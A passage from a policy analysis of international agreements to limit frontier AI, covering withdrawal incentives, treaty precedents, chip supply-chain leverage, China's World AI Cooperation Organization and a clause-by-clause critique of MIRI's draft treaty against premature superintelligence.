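The last column gives the level of D above which defection is never worthwhile, even for a state certain to win the race if it avoids catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie print this level as 1/U, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, the correct figure is 33%, not 67%. The mistake is more dangerous when winning is worth more. At U = 3, the printed formula puts the risk of catastrophe needed to deter everyone at 33%, but the correct figure is 67%.

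The model's weakest assumption is that losing the race is as bad as the catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth L, staying is rational when

(1 − D) × (U × W + L × (1 − W)) < 1.

With L = 0.5 and the other values unchanged, W must be below 0.61 instead of 0.74. The leader with an 80% chance of winning would need a D above 23%. Defection becomes more attractive because failure is less harmful.

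The inequality also leaves out each government's fear that the other will defect first. With the original values and a W of 0.7, defecting first is worth 0.945, slightly less than the agreement, but defecting second is worth only 0.405. A government that put the chance of its rival defecting first at more than about 9% would do better to defect immediately. At a W of 0.6, that threshold rises to 41%. A rumour could therefore be enough to end an agreement that only just passes the test, and faster detection reduces this risk by lowering W.

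All these numbers are guesses about how governments think. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% partly on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. An American president might believe that the risk is close to zero and that victory is worth far more than 1.5. The model is most useful for showing that drafters can reduce W by making exit slow and visible, though they can do little about U.

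### Making exit more expensive

Long notice is the simplest method. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends only four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and the parties would need to react before an outsider who was catching up overtook them. Roughly 70% of the 86 agreements it cites for comparison require longer notice. But if an outsider threatens all the parties, they can raise the limit together. Individual withdrawal mostly matters when one party wants an advantage over the others, and in that case a year's notice, which MIRI's draft also provides, is more sensible.

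If a departing state expels the inspectors before its notice period ends, the other parties should be free to suspend their own limits at once. Otherwise the departing state could exceed the limits unobserved while the others were still bound by them.

Shared assets deter withdrawal more strongly if they are somewhere the departing state cannot seize them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew. A promise to return chips already installed in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be a much weaker deterrent, because collecting them by force would risk a war.

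Losing the supply of new chips would hurt more slowly. Aarne and Petrie point out that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips and suggest that the parties could deliberately keep it that way. The United States would suffer if Taiwan and the Netherlands stopped exporting to it, but both depend on American protection and might hesitate to do so. China already makes many of its own chips, so the threat would be weaker there. Existing chips in either country would keep working for years, so a race might be over before shortages mattered.

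Hardware that needs other states' approval to operate would act faster, but a leading power would resist it most, because it would prevent withdrawal as well as discourage it.

Treaties could also make the domestic decision to withdraw harder. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress. An AI treaty could make a notice of withdrawal valid only if the state's legislature had approved it. This would restrain the United States more than China, where the legislature does not oppose the party leadership, so it should supplement the other methods.

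### Would a state enter a treaty it could not leave?

The obvious objection is that each of these measures gives the leading powers another reason to stay out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* ranks preserving sovereignty above verifiability, partly because governments could change their views on AI faster than on most other subjects. A state with no lawful way to leave may also cheat, which is worse for the other parties than an open withdrawal with a year's notice.

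The objection is persuasive against a treaty that nobody can leave, but less so against one that bars withdrawal for a fixed period. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy accepted a bar of about 14 years in the Washington Naval Treaty, when battleships were their most important weapons. Few governments would accept 14 years for AI, but two or three might be possible, followed by a right to leave with a year's notice. A leading power would give up some freedom, and in return its main rival could not leave suddenly either. That exchange is worth most to a state that fears falling behind, so a leading power confident of staying ahead might still refuse it.

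The treaty should also say what happens to the other parties when a leading power withdraws. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end just because it has fewer parties than it needed to enter into force. The others would still be bound, while the state that left could train AI systems outside the treaty's limits. The remaining parties should have the right to withdraw as well within 30 days, or to stay and relax the limits by a two-thirds vote.

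## Going ahead when a leading power stays out

A treaty with a sensible entry-into-force clause could take effect without the United States, China or both. It would bind only its parties, whose options would depend on who stayed out. If one leader stays out, the parties may control something it needs, but if both stay out, the treaty covers hardly any frontier developers. If a leader joins and later defies the rules, the other parties can at least hold it to its promise.

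### Four treaties that great powers did not all join

| Treaty | In force since | Parties | Main absentees | How it reaches outsiders | Effect on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 198 | Now none | Trade bans | Holdouts joined |
| Landmine ban | 1999 | About 160 | United States, Russia, China | Stigma | Some stopped making or exporting mines |
| International Criminal Court | 2002 | More than 120 | United States, Russia, China | Jurisdiction over crimes on members' territory | Arrest warrants, followed by American sanctions |
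| Nuclear weapons ban | 2021 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Stigma | No disarmament |

The Montreal Protocol has the best record. Its parties had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. South Korea, whose manufacturers depended on exports, joined in 1992. Trade restrictions later put pressure on the United States too. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers a newer group of refrigerants, bars trade in them with non-parties from 2033. American manufacturers warned that they would lose export markets, and in September 2022 the Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27. Some of those manufacturers also held patents on the replacement chemicals, so the trade ban does not deserve all the credit. The United States had also helped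 to found the Protocol, so the parties never had to use the ban against a hostile superpower.

The landmine ban has no trade measures against countries that stay out. The number of countries that make anti-personnel mines has still fallen from more than 50 to about a dozen, and several countries outside the treaty have stopped exporting them. But the United States stopped exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, so the treaty may have strengthened a change already under way. Policies adopted outside a treaty are also easy to reverse. The Biden administration limited American use of the mines to the Korean peninsula in 2022, then agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban.

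Five parties have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. All five border Russia, which never joined and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. A withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine instead announced a suspension in July 2025, although the treaty does not provide for one. An AI treaty would probably also lose first the members that had most to fear from the absent power.

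The International Criminal Court goes further than the landmine ban, because it claims the right to try anyone, including citizens of non-members such as the United States and Russia, for serious crimes committed on a member's territory. In March 2020 its appeals judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that covered alleged torture by American forces and the CIA. The United States put sanctions on the prosecutor in September 2020 and lifted them in April 2021. A new prosecutor then set the American part of the case aside, citing limited resources.

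President Trump resumed the sanctions in February 2025, mainly because the Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of the year they covered eight judges and three prosecutors. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts and that even European banks were refusing him services. The Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. An AI inspectorate would be just as exposed if it kept its records on an American or Chinese cloud service, so it should choose its suppliers and banks before it publishes its first unwelcome report.

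From 2002 the United States also pressed the Court's members to promise never to hand Americans over to it, and cut military aid to some that refused. About 100 countries signed such agreements. Judith Kelley, a political scientist, found in 2007 that members that valued the Court and the rule of law were more likely to refuse, even when refusing hurt them. A treaty's early members should therefore include some that would keep to it under pressure, as well as those with useful exports.

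The nuclear weapons ban has had the least effect on the states it was aimed at. In 2017, 122 countries voted for the text, but no nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined. Supporters credit it with persuading some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make the weapons. But the nuclear-armed states have kept modernising their arsenals, and the treaty creates no benefits that its parties could withhold from them.

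### Barrett's account of self-enforcing treaties

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has spent three decades studying why some of these treaties hold and others do not. No world government exists to force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so Barrett argues that a treaty is stable only if no party would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He set out the idea in a 1994 paper and developed it in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003).

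A simple version of his model has 20 identical countries. A country that adopts a limit on some dangerous activity loses c = 3.5 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b = 1. If all 20 adopt the limit, each has a net gain of 20 − 3.5 = 16.5. But no country will act alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1.

A group of four can cooperate, since each member gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. No member leaves, because the other three would then find their limits no longer worthwhile and drop them. A fifth member would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, but by leaving it could get 4 from the other four countries' limits without limiting itself. The stable treaty therefore has four members out of 20. In general, its size is c / b, rounded up to a whole number. A treaty therefore attracts many members only when the net gain from cooperation is small.

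Trade measures change the result. Suppose each country also gains 0.5 from trading with each of the others, and that parties refuse to trade with non-parties. A country deciding whether to join when k of the other 19 are already parties would keep its trade with those k and lose its trade with the rest. It is better off joining if

1 − 3.5 + 0.5k > 0.5 × (19 − k),

which means that k must be more than 12. Once 13 countries have joined, the others want to follow. With much smaller numbers, the members would rather leave, because they have cut themselves off from most of their trade. The parties should therefore postpone a trade ban until they have enough members to pass this tipping point.

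A threat to stop trading must also be credible, because carrying it out would also hurt the countries that make it. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because, without a ban, production of the chemicals could have moved to non-parties. Stopping the trade protected the parties even if it persuaded nobody to join. A ban on selling AI chips to an outsider has the same advantage, since it would slow the outsider's training even if its government didn't change its mind.

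AI fits the model less well, partly because countries are not identical. Trade with the United States is worth more to most of them than trade with a dozen smaller partners. The benefits of each country's limits may also not be cumulative. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett separates problems where every country's effort counts, such as climate change, from "weakest link" problems such as eradicating smallpox, where one country's failure can undo everyone else's work. If a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, limits adopted by 18 countries would achieve little while the other two raced. The parties would then have less reason to keep their own limits and more reason to spend money on bringing in the absent leader.

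### What the supplier states control

The strongest levers outside the two leading powers are in the supply chain for AI chips. The figures below are for 2024 and 2025.

| Input | Who controls it | Reliance on American customers | When a cut-off would hurt | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker | About a sixth of ASML's sales | After years, though servicing matters sooner | A prototype |
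| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan, with roughly nine tenths | About 70% of TSMC's sales, counting all of North America | Within months | SMIC, with older methods and lower output |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, with about four fifths | More than 60% of SK Hynix's sales | Within months | CXMT and Huawei, at an early stage |

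The export restrictions that would hurt the United States fastest would also do the most damage to the countries imposing them. If Taiwan stopped selling to American customers, TSMC would lose most of its revenue. The Netherlands would lose much less by refusing to sell new chipmaking machines, but the effect would take years. The United States also has partial substitutes. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, and Micron, an American company, is one of the three large makers of high-bandwidth memory. ASML's machines depend on a light source built in San Diego, so the United States could stop ASML from supplying anyone else.

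China is more exposed to a cut-off, but it has already faced one for years. ASML has never been allowed to ship it an extreme ultraviolet machine. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C processors in 2026, equal to about 3% of the number of frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, and that the government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Supplier states therefore have leverage over China for a few more years, but each year of restrictions gives Chinese companies more reason to replace foreign suppliers.

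Other sources of leverage are weaker. Gulf countries offer land, money and cheap energy for data centres, but both leading powers can build them at home. Many of the best researchers in American laboratories come from China, India and Europe, but their home governments cannot order them back.

Access to customers is more useful. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, no matter where it trained the model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that want European customers will apparently accept European rules even when their own government dislikes those rules. But this method can't stop a company from training a dangerous model that it doesn't sell in Europe.

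Open-weight models further weaken the threat of losing access to foreign markets. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), describes a Chinese strategy of making freely downloadable models the world's default. She doubts that it will be profitable, since nobody can charge much for something that anyone can copy. With little revenue from these models, Chinese developers would have less to lose if a foreign market closed to them.

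### Could suppliers withstand retaliation?

Recent cases suggest that one country acting alone would struggle. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes cheap, simple chips for cars. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers on several continents began to run short because they had no substitutes. The Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

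South Korea held out longer in 2017, after it let the United States install an anti-missile system that China opposed. The number of Chinese visitors fell by about half, and China closed most of the local shops of Lotte, the company that had provided the site. South Korea kept the system but indicated that it would not add another. It had American support in that dispute, but in a dispute with the United States it would face the country that keeps about 28,500 troops on its territory to deter North Korea. The other supplier states have the same problem, which is a more serious obstacle than any tariff.

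China also has leverage through rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced export controls that would have covered foreign products containing even tiny amounts of these metals, then suspended them after a truce with Washington. If China joined an AI treaty and the United States did not, China could use its supplies to support the other parties. If China stayed out, the parties would need stockpiles before imposing restrictions on it.

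Suppliers could reduce the risk by passing the same export law, having it take effect on the same day, and sharing the losses through a fund, so that Taiwan did not pay alone for a policy that protected everyone. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the whole EU respond with trade measures to economic pressure on one member, but it protects only EU members. None of these arrangements replaces an American security guarantee, so suppliers are unlikely to embargo the United States unless they think AI is more dangerous to them than losing American protection.

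Supplier states would lose much less under a milder measure. They could sell to everyone but record each chip, require a location check and publish totals by country. The parties would then know how much computing capacity the leading power that stayed out had bought. The United States would also find it harder to justify retaliating, because its own lawmakers want reporting conditions on chips sold abroad.

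Trade law is a smaller problem. WTO rules have an exception for some measures that members take to protect their essential security interests, though a 2019 panel ruled that it could review whether the exception's conditions were met. No state brought a formal WTO case against the Montreal Protocol's trade bans. The United States would find it awkward to complain about restrictions on AI chips, because it relies on the same exception to defend its own restrictions on China.

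Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to its joining a treaty as one. The WTO admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty could copy that wording. Otherwise Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would have no formal part in an agreement that depended on those chips.

### Proposals for agreements among middle powers

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant American technology companies. His aim was to keep a choice of suppliers, not to limit what the two leading powers build.

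*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal. A coalition would forbid its members to develop superintelligence and put economic pressure on states that continued to develop it, with the pressure increasing as the coalition grew. This follows Barrett's logic, because each new member makes staying out less attractive. But the first few members would face retaliation when the coalition was at its weakest.

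A drafter could address this by letting states join before the trade measures take effect. The measures would start only when the parties included, say, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, or controlled 80% of the supply of two essential inputs. Until then, members would risk little by signing. The leading powers would still try to win over one of the four, probably with a defence or trade deal, so a condition based on shares of supply is safer than one that names every supplier.

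### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created an organisation that the United States has not joined. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). In an article-by-article analysis, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, noted that Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN were also founders.

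Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31. Georgia and Tanzania signed the same day and Dominica a day earlier, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. By mid-August there were 38 signatories (ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026)).

The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature approved it on November 6, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. The published decision is a single sentence and contains no reservation.

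China has no formal veto. A council of all the members makes each decision. It must first try to reach consensus, and if that fails it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting. Two thirds of the membership must attend. If all 38 signatories ratified, at least 26 would have to attend, and if exactly 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. If all 38 voted, any 13 could block one. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough in a council of 29, but two thirds of the 20 members needed for a quorum is 13.3, so a decision would take 14 votes unless somebody abstained. He also warns that a council of three could act on a single vote, but that could happen only if every other member present abstained.

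On paper, then, the other members can outvote China, the strongest member, but they can't vote to do much that would restrict it. The functions that Magliveras lists include matching suppliers of AI with countries that want it, training officials, aligning technical standards and governance rules, and supporting open-source software. The organisation is limited to civilian AI. China has accepted an equal vote in a body that can't order it to stop anything, because none of the listed functions covers inspections, limits on training AI models, or penalties.

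Magliveras suggests that the organisation might one day produce binding principles. That would go far beyond the functions he describes, and a member that disliked the principles could leave after a year's notice. He sees the organisation as aimed mainly at Asia and Africa, not Western countries. A Chinese government spokesman described a similar purpose in November, saying that the work would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reported.

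China is more likely to gain influence through the models and equipment it supplies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, thinks these products, rather than documents, may spread Chinese standards, and that the members may support Chinese positions at the UN. She adds that sudden changes in American policy, including brief licensing requirements for foreign access to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the more predictable partner. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones, so Blablová thinks the organisation could do some good by encouraging stricter testing.

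The funding rules of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, also leave room for donors to influence it. Members pay according to their contribution classes, but the organisation can accept donations from governments, companies and individuals if its council approves. A treaty body that inspected AI developers should not take money from them, or depend on one large donor it might have to accuse.

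The United States had started its own coalition, Pax Silica, in 2025. It is a non-binding initiative that covers supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, and about two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. At its summit in June 2026, three weeks before the Shanghai signing, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework for AI and unveiled a declaration that treats the technology mainly as an opportunity (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). In August the State Department drafted a letter warning the declaration's 35 signatories that they would probably lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined China's. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to belong to both, according to ChinaTechNews' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026).

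The draft's message to countries is that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". China's foreign ministry replied that each country could choose its own partners (ChinaTechNews, *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides in AI race*, 2026).

The American letter uses exclusion much as the Montreal Protocol's parties did, to penalize countries for staying on the other side. But Pax Silica does not require its members to limit dangerous AI, so they gain a supplier but no protection. The letter also shows the problem a security treaty led by China would face. South Korea and Japan, whose exports would give the treaty leverage over the United States, would have to risk their place in the American supply chain to sign it. A treaty meant to bring in both leading powers would have a better chance if neither hosted it, chaired it or wrote the first draft.

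The Shanghai organisation can still have a modest effect on American companies. If its members agreed on the same safety tests for AI that their governments buy, an American developer would have to pass those tests to sell to the Indonesian or Brazilian government. The organisation could not ask the American government for anything. If the United States applied to join, it would need the council's approval, which 13 of 38 members could refuse.

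### What the parties can do in each case

The parties would have the most leverage if the United States joined and China stayed out. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea could jointly restrict sales of chips and chipmaking machines, as several of them already do, and taking part would not endanger any supplier's alliance with the United States. But China might treat the treaty as another export control, so the parties would need to accept the limits themselves and promise in the text that China would get the same access to chips as anyone else on the day inspectors certified its compliance.

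If China joined and the United States stayed out, the same suppliers would be reluctant to act. The parties could still record chip sales, inspect American companies' data centres on their territory and require tests before a model went on sale. China would be unlikely to accept strict limits in return for so little, so it needs the right to defer them until the United States joins.

If the United States and China both stay out, the remaining states could build what a later treaty would need, including a trained inspectorate, tests that work on both countries' hardware and a register of chips. Their supply restrictions and training limits would start when either country ratified, so the first to join would immediately gain partners with leverage over the other. The remaining states should avoid copying the nuclear weapons ban, because most of them would give up nothing by promising not to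 train frontier models, and the promise would not change what happens in California or Beijing.

A leading power that joined and then broke the rules would leave evidence, such as chip counts, sealed records and inspectors' reports. The other parties would also have clearer legal rights than they have against a power that never joined. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of every other party, each of them may suspend its own obligations towards all parties. A breach of an AI limit probably meets that condition. The treaty should offer smaller responses first, because if every party suspended its limits at once, the offender would in effect have ended the treaty without withdrawing from it.

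A country that defies a treaty may cooperate under a later government. Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out of the International Criminal Court in 2019, but the Court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal. In March 2025, under a new president who had fallen out with the Duterte family, Philippine police arrested him and sent him to The Hague. No court could have an American or Chinese leader arrested this way while their government protected them. But a treaty could still keep its cases open and publish its terms of return, so that a later government could come back into compliance without negotiating a new agreement.

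## Checking one complete draft for exemptions

MIRI's proposed treaty covers most of the choices discussed so far, including votes, inspections, penalties and exit, so a drafter can check it for exemptions clause by clause. Scher and three colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They offer the text as an example for governments to negotiate over and describe its numbers as guesses. An older version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has nearly the same limits, but its 15-seat council decides on inspections and violations by majority vote. The newer version replaces that council with one made up of only the United States and China, either of which can block almost any decision.

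### What the draft forbids

The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI until researchers know how to do it safely, which MIRI thinks could take decades. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the run in advance, give inspectors supervised access to the code and data, use only approved methods and get permission to start. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The cap on further training of existing models is stricter, at 10²³ operations, because anyone can download many of these models and nobody can take them back.

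Each party would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI estimates that they would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could do little harm. The draft also restricts research into more efficient chips and training methods, which would otherwise let developers achieve more within the same limits.

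The training limit is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The authors would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose a cautious number.

These limits are the same for every country. The exemptions come from the rules on who applies them.

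### Who applies the rules

| Article | Decision | Who makes it | If the United States or China objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Budget, policy and choice of Director-General | Council, by consensus | No decision |
| III | Emergency change to a threshold | Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days |
| IV | Permission to train between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors | No training |
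| VI | Sale of chipmaking equipment, even between parties | Council, by consensus | No sale |
| X | Challenge inspection | Council, by consensus | No inspection |
| XI | Finding of noncompliance | Council | No finding |
| XII | Review of an attack on an AI project | Council | No finding against the attacker |
| XIV | Amendment | Council, by consensus | No amendment |

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding that leads to penalties almost certainly qualifies. Each council member can also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who track chips and coordinate inspections. The council may invite other parties to join its debates, but they cannot vote.

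The Director-General, who heads the technical body, can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous. This gives the treaty some speed, but either leading power can end the change by refusing to approve it after 30 days. It is unclear from the text whether either could veto it sooner. Neither power alone can dismiss the Director-General, which protects one who displeases either of them. But the draft has no rule for what happens if the two powers can't agree on a successor or a budget, so either could gradually disable the technical body, much as the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body.

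### The same veto can restrain or protect

Article IV binds both leading powers. An American company could not start a training run of 10²³ operations without written approval from a Chinese inspector at the site, and American inspectors would have the same power in China. Either side can withhold approval without giving a reason. The technical body can allow exceptions to the 10²⁴ limit, such as for medical technology, but either power can veto those too. If the two governments quarrel and withhold approval, neither can lawfully train a large model.

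Article X has the opposite effect from Article IV, under which a failed vote leaves a developer without permission to train. If China suspects a hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States can prevent an inspection by voting no, and China could do the same for a site in Inner Mongolia. Each could also block a finding against itself under Article XI. Mutual consent therefore works well for declared training but badly for secret training, which a cheating government would choose.

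The technical body can order a developer to pause a declared training run that shows worrying results, but the host government could veto the order. It could probably also veto a decision to switch off a site that was too hard to monitor. The draft allows lighter monitoring at sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies. MIRI acknowledges that other countries might see this as unfair.

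The host of a challenge inspection has a second way to obstruct it. Both the host and the requesting party must approve the inspectors, so the host could reject one name after another while its engineers cleared the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can reject inspectors in advance, but not after it receives notice of an inspection.

The other inspection terms are reasonable, but they matter only if the suspected power has already agreed to the inspection. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials can search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. No party has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.

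### Easier to attack than to inspect

Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state belongs to the treaty. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The evidence must be credible, the action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the attacker should try sanctions and similar measures first. The attacker doesn't need anyone's permission, so China could sabotage a suspected data centre in Nevada without American consent, even though it would need that consent to inspect the site.

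The draft is clearly meant to prevent this result. It describes force as a last resort and sets short deadlines for disputes, so that governments will wait for a ruling before they act. An accused party must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the United States can veto the ruling, so China has little reason to wait for it.

The council reviews each attack afterwards, and a country with a veto can also use it to protect itself at this stage. If the United States bombed a data centre in Brazil by mistake, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. Brazil would have promised in advance not to retaliate against a justified attack, and would have no other treaty body to ask whether this attack was justified.

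The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not obviously an armed attack, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The parties can promise not to punish one another for using force, but they cannot make it lawful against a country that never agreed to the treaty.

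### What the two leaders can do together

The exemptions discussed so far protect one leading power from the other. Article XIV also lets the United States and China exempt themselves jointly, because an amendment takes effect for every party as soon as those two agree on it. The other parties can recommend changes, read the council's explanation of its own proposals and attend a review conference every three years. The article would not stop the two leaders from raising the training limit for themselves alone.

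A party that objected could leave, but it would have to give up a great deal. Article XV requires a departing state to give a year's notice and make the usual claim that its supreme interests are at stake. During that year, it must send its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, to a place the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. South Korea might have to dismantle its best chip factories to leave. MIRI admits that these terms go beyond any precedent it could readily find, and defends them as a way to make an attack on the departing state less likely.

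The same terms are weaker against a leading AI power. If the United States withdrew, it would still sit on the council during its notice period, so it could veto a finding that it had kept its chips. The other parties would then have to accept the veto or use force.

Other countries would also depend on the United States and China day to day. A French developer would need American and Chinese approval for any training run above 10²² operations, while France would have no say over American or Chinese runs. The technical body would pass its information about French runs to both governments. A Dutch sale of chipmaking machines to Japan would also need the consent of both.

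### How the draft differs from its precedents

According to the commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors". That Board belongs to the IAEA, and the council resembles it only slightly, because the Board has 35 members and can find a state in breach by simple majority. A council made up only of states with vetoes is closer to the UN Security Council without its elected members.

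The authors model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. They kept the short-notice inspection but reversed the rule for what happens when members disagree. They also took their dispute procedure from the convention, but shortened the deadline for an explanation from ten days to five and left out the voting rules. Article VIII of the convention (under *The Conference of the States Parties*) makes the conference of all members the organisation's principal organ and lets it decide by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. MIRI's older version had a similar conference, with one vote for each party, but the newer version has no such conference.

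MIRI also cites American and Russian nuclear treaties such as New START, which left verification to the two countries. These are better precedents for a council of two, but they gave each side a right to inspect without the other's vote. The treaties covered only declared sites, which MIRI's draft would also monitor continuously. For undeclared sites, the draft is weaker than the chemical treaty it was modelled on.

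### MIRI's defence

The authors' main argument is that no agreement can work without both leading powers. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody restrained the others, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in July 2026, therefore concludes that the treaty must accommodate both countries' strategic interests. A small council can also change the rules quickly. Other states might join it later, but MIRI's *Summary* describes its members as "initially and perhaps ultimately" only the United States and China.

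Their second argument is that neither government would rely on the council anyway. Each would run its own verification programme, using satellites, spies and other intelligence. The parties would promise not to hide anything from these methods, and the technical body would give both governments everything it learned. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Abecassis, a co-author, has since compared the arrangement to a defensive alliance of former enemies facing an urgent common threat.

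The first argument is a persuasive reason to give both powers a large role, but it does not show that they need a veto over inspections of themselves. The second argument works best for large sites. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find a data centre with 10,000 H100s fairly easily, is unsure about one with 1,000, and thinks finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. By its figures, 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. A government that suspected a site of either size would often need to go inside to be sure, and MIRI itself lists inspections among the most useful methods for both.

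One government's private knowledge of a violation is also less useful than a shared finding. If Chinese intelligence discovered a secret American training run, Beijing could accuse Washington, but Kenya or Japan would have to decide whether to believe it. An inspection would give them independent evidence. It would also discourage cheating, because the sooner a violation is detected, the less a government can expect to gain by breaking the agreement first.

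The comparison with an alliance assumes that both governments fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. The authors recognise that this is not yet true and expect political will to grow in stages, starting with shared information and notice of large training runs. If both governments did come to fear superintelligence more, they would have more reason to accept inspections that neither could block.

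### If one leader leaves or never joins

The draft does even worse on the test of refusal to join. It has no article on entry into force and names the United States and China as the council's first members. If the United States left before anyone else joined the council, China would be the only member and its vote alone would make a consensus, so it could amend the treaty and order inspections in every other party. Until China changed Article IV, though, developers everywhere would still need approval from American inspectors.

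Naming the two countries also causes trouble if the ranking changes. An Indian or European developer might lead in the 2030s, but its government could join the council only if both existing members agreed. A declining power would keep its veto. The treaty could instead give the leading roles to the two parties with the most AI computing capacity, measured annually. If only one such power had joined, the other parties should take over the missing member's vote.

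MIRI's older version would work better if a member were absent. It reserves five of its 15 council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten. Without the United States, the remaining 14 members could still vote and reach a majority.

### Three clauses rewritten

The simplest way to reduce the exemptions is to keep the leaders' vetoes where a failed vote leaves a limit in place, and remove them where it protects a suspect. Three changes would do most of this. The first is to Article X, on challenge inspections:

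> Any party may request an inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless ten members of a 15-seat council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the host nor the requesting party votes. The host may reject inspectors when they join the official list, but not after a request arrives. Refusing entry is a breach of this agreement. No party may attack a site while its host is admitting inspectors.

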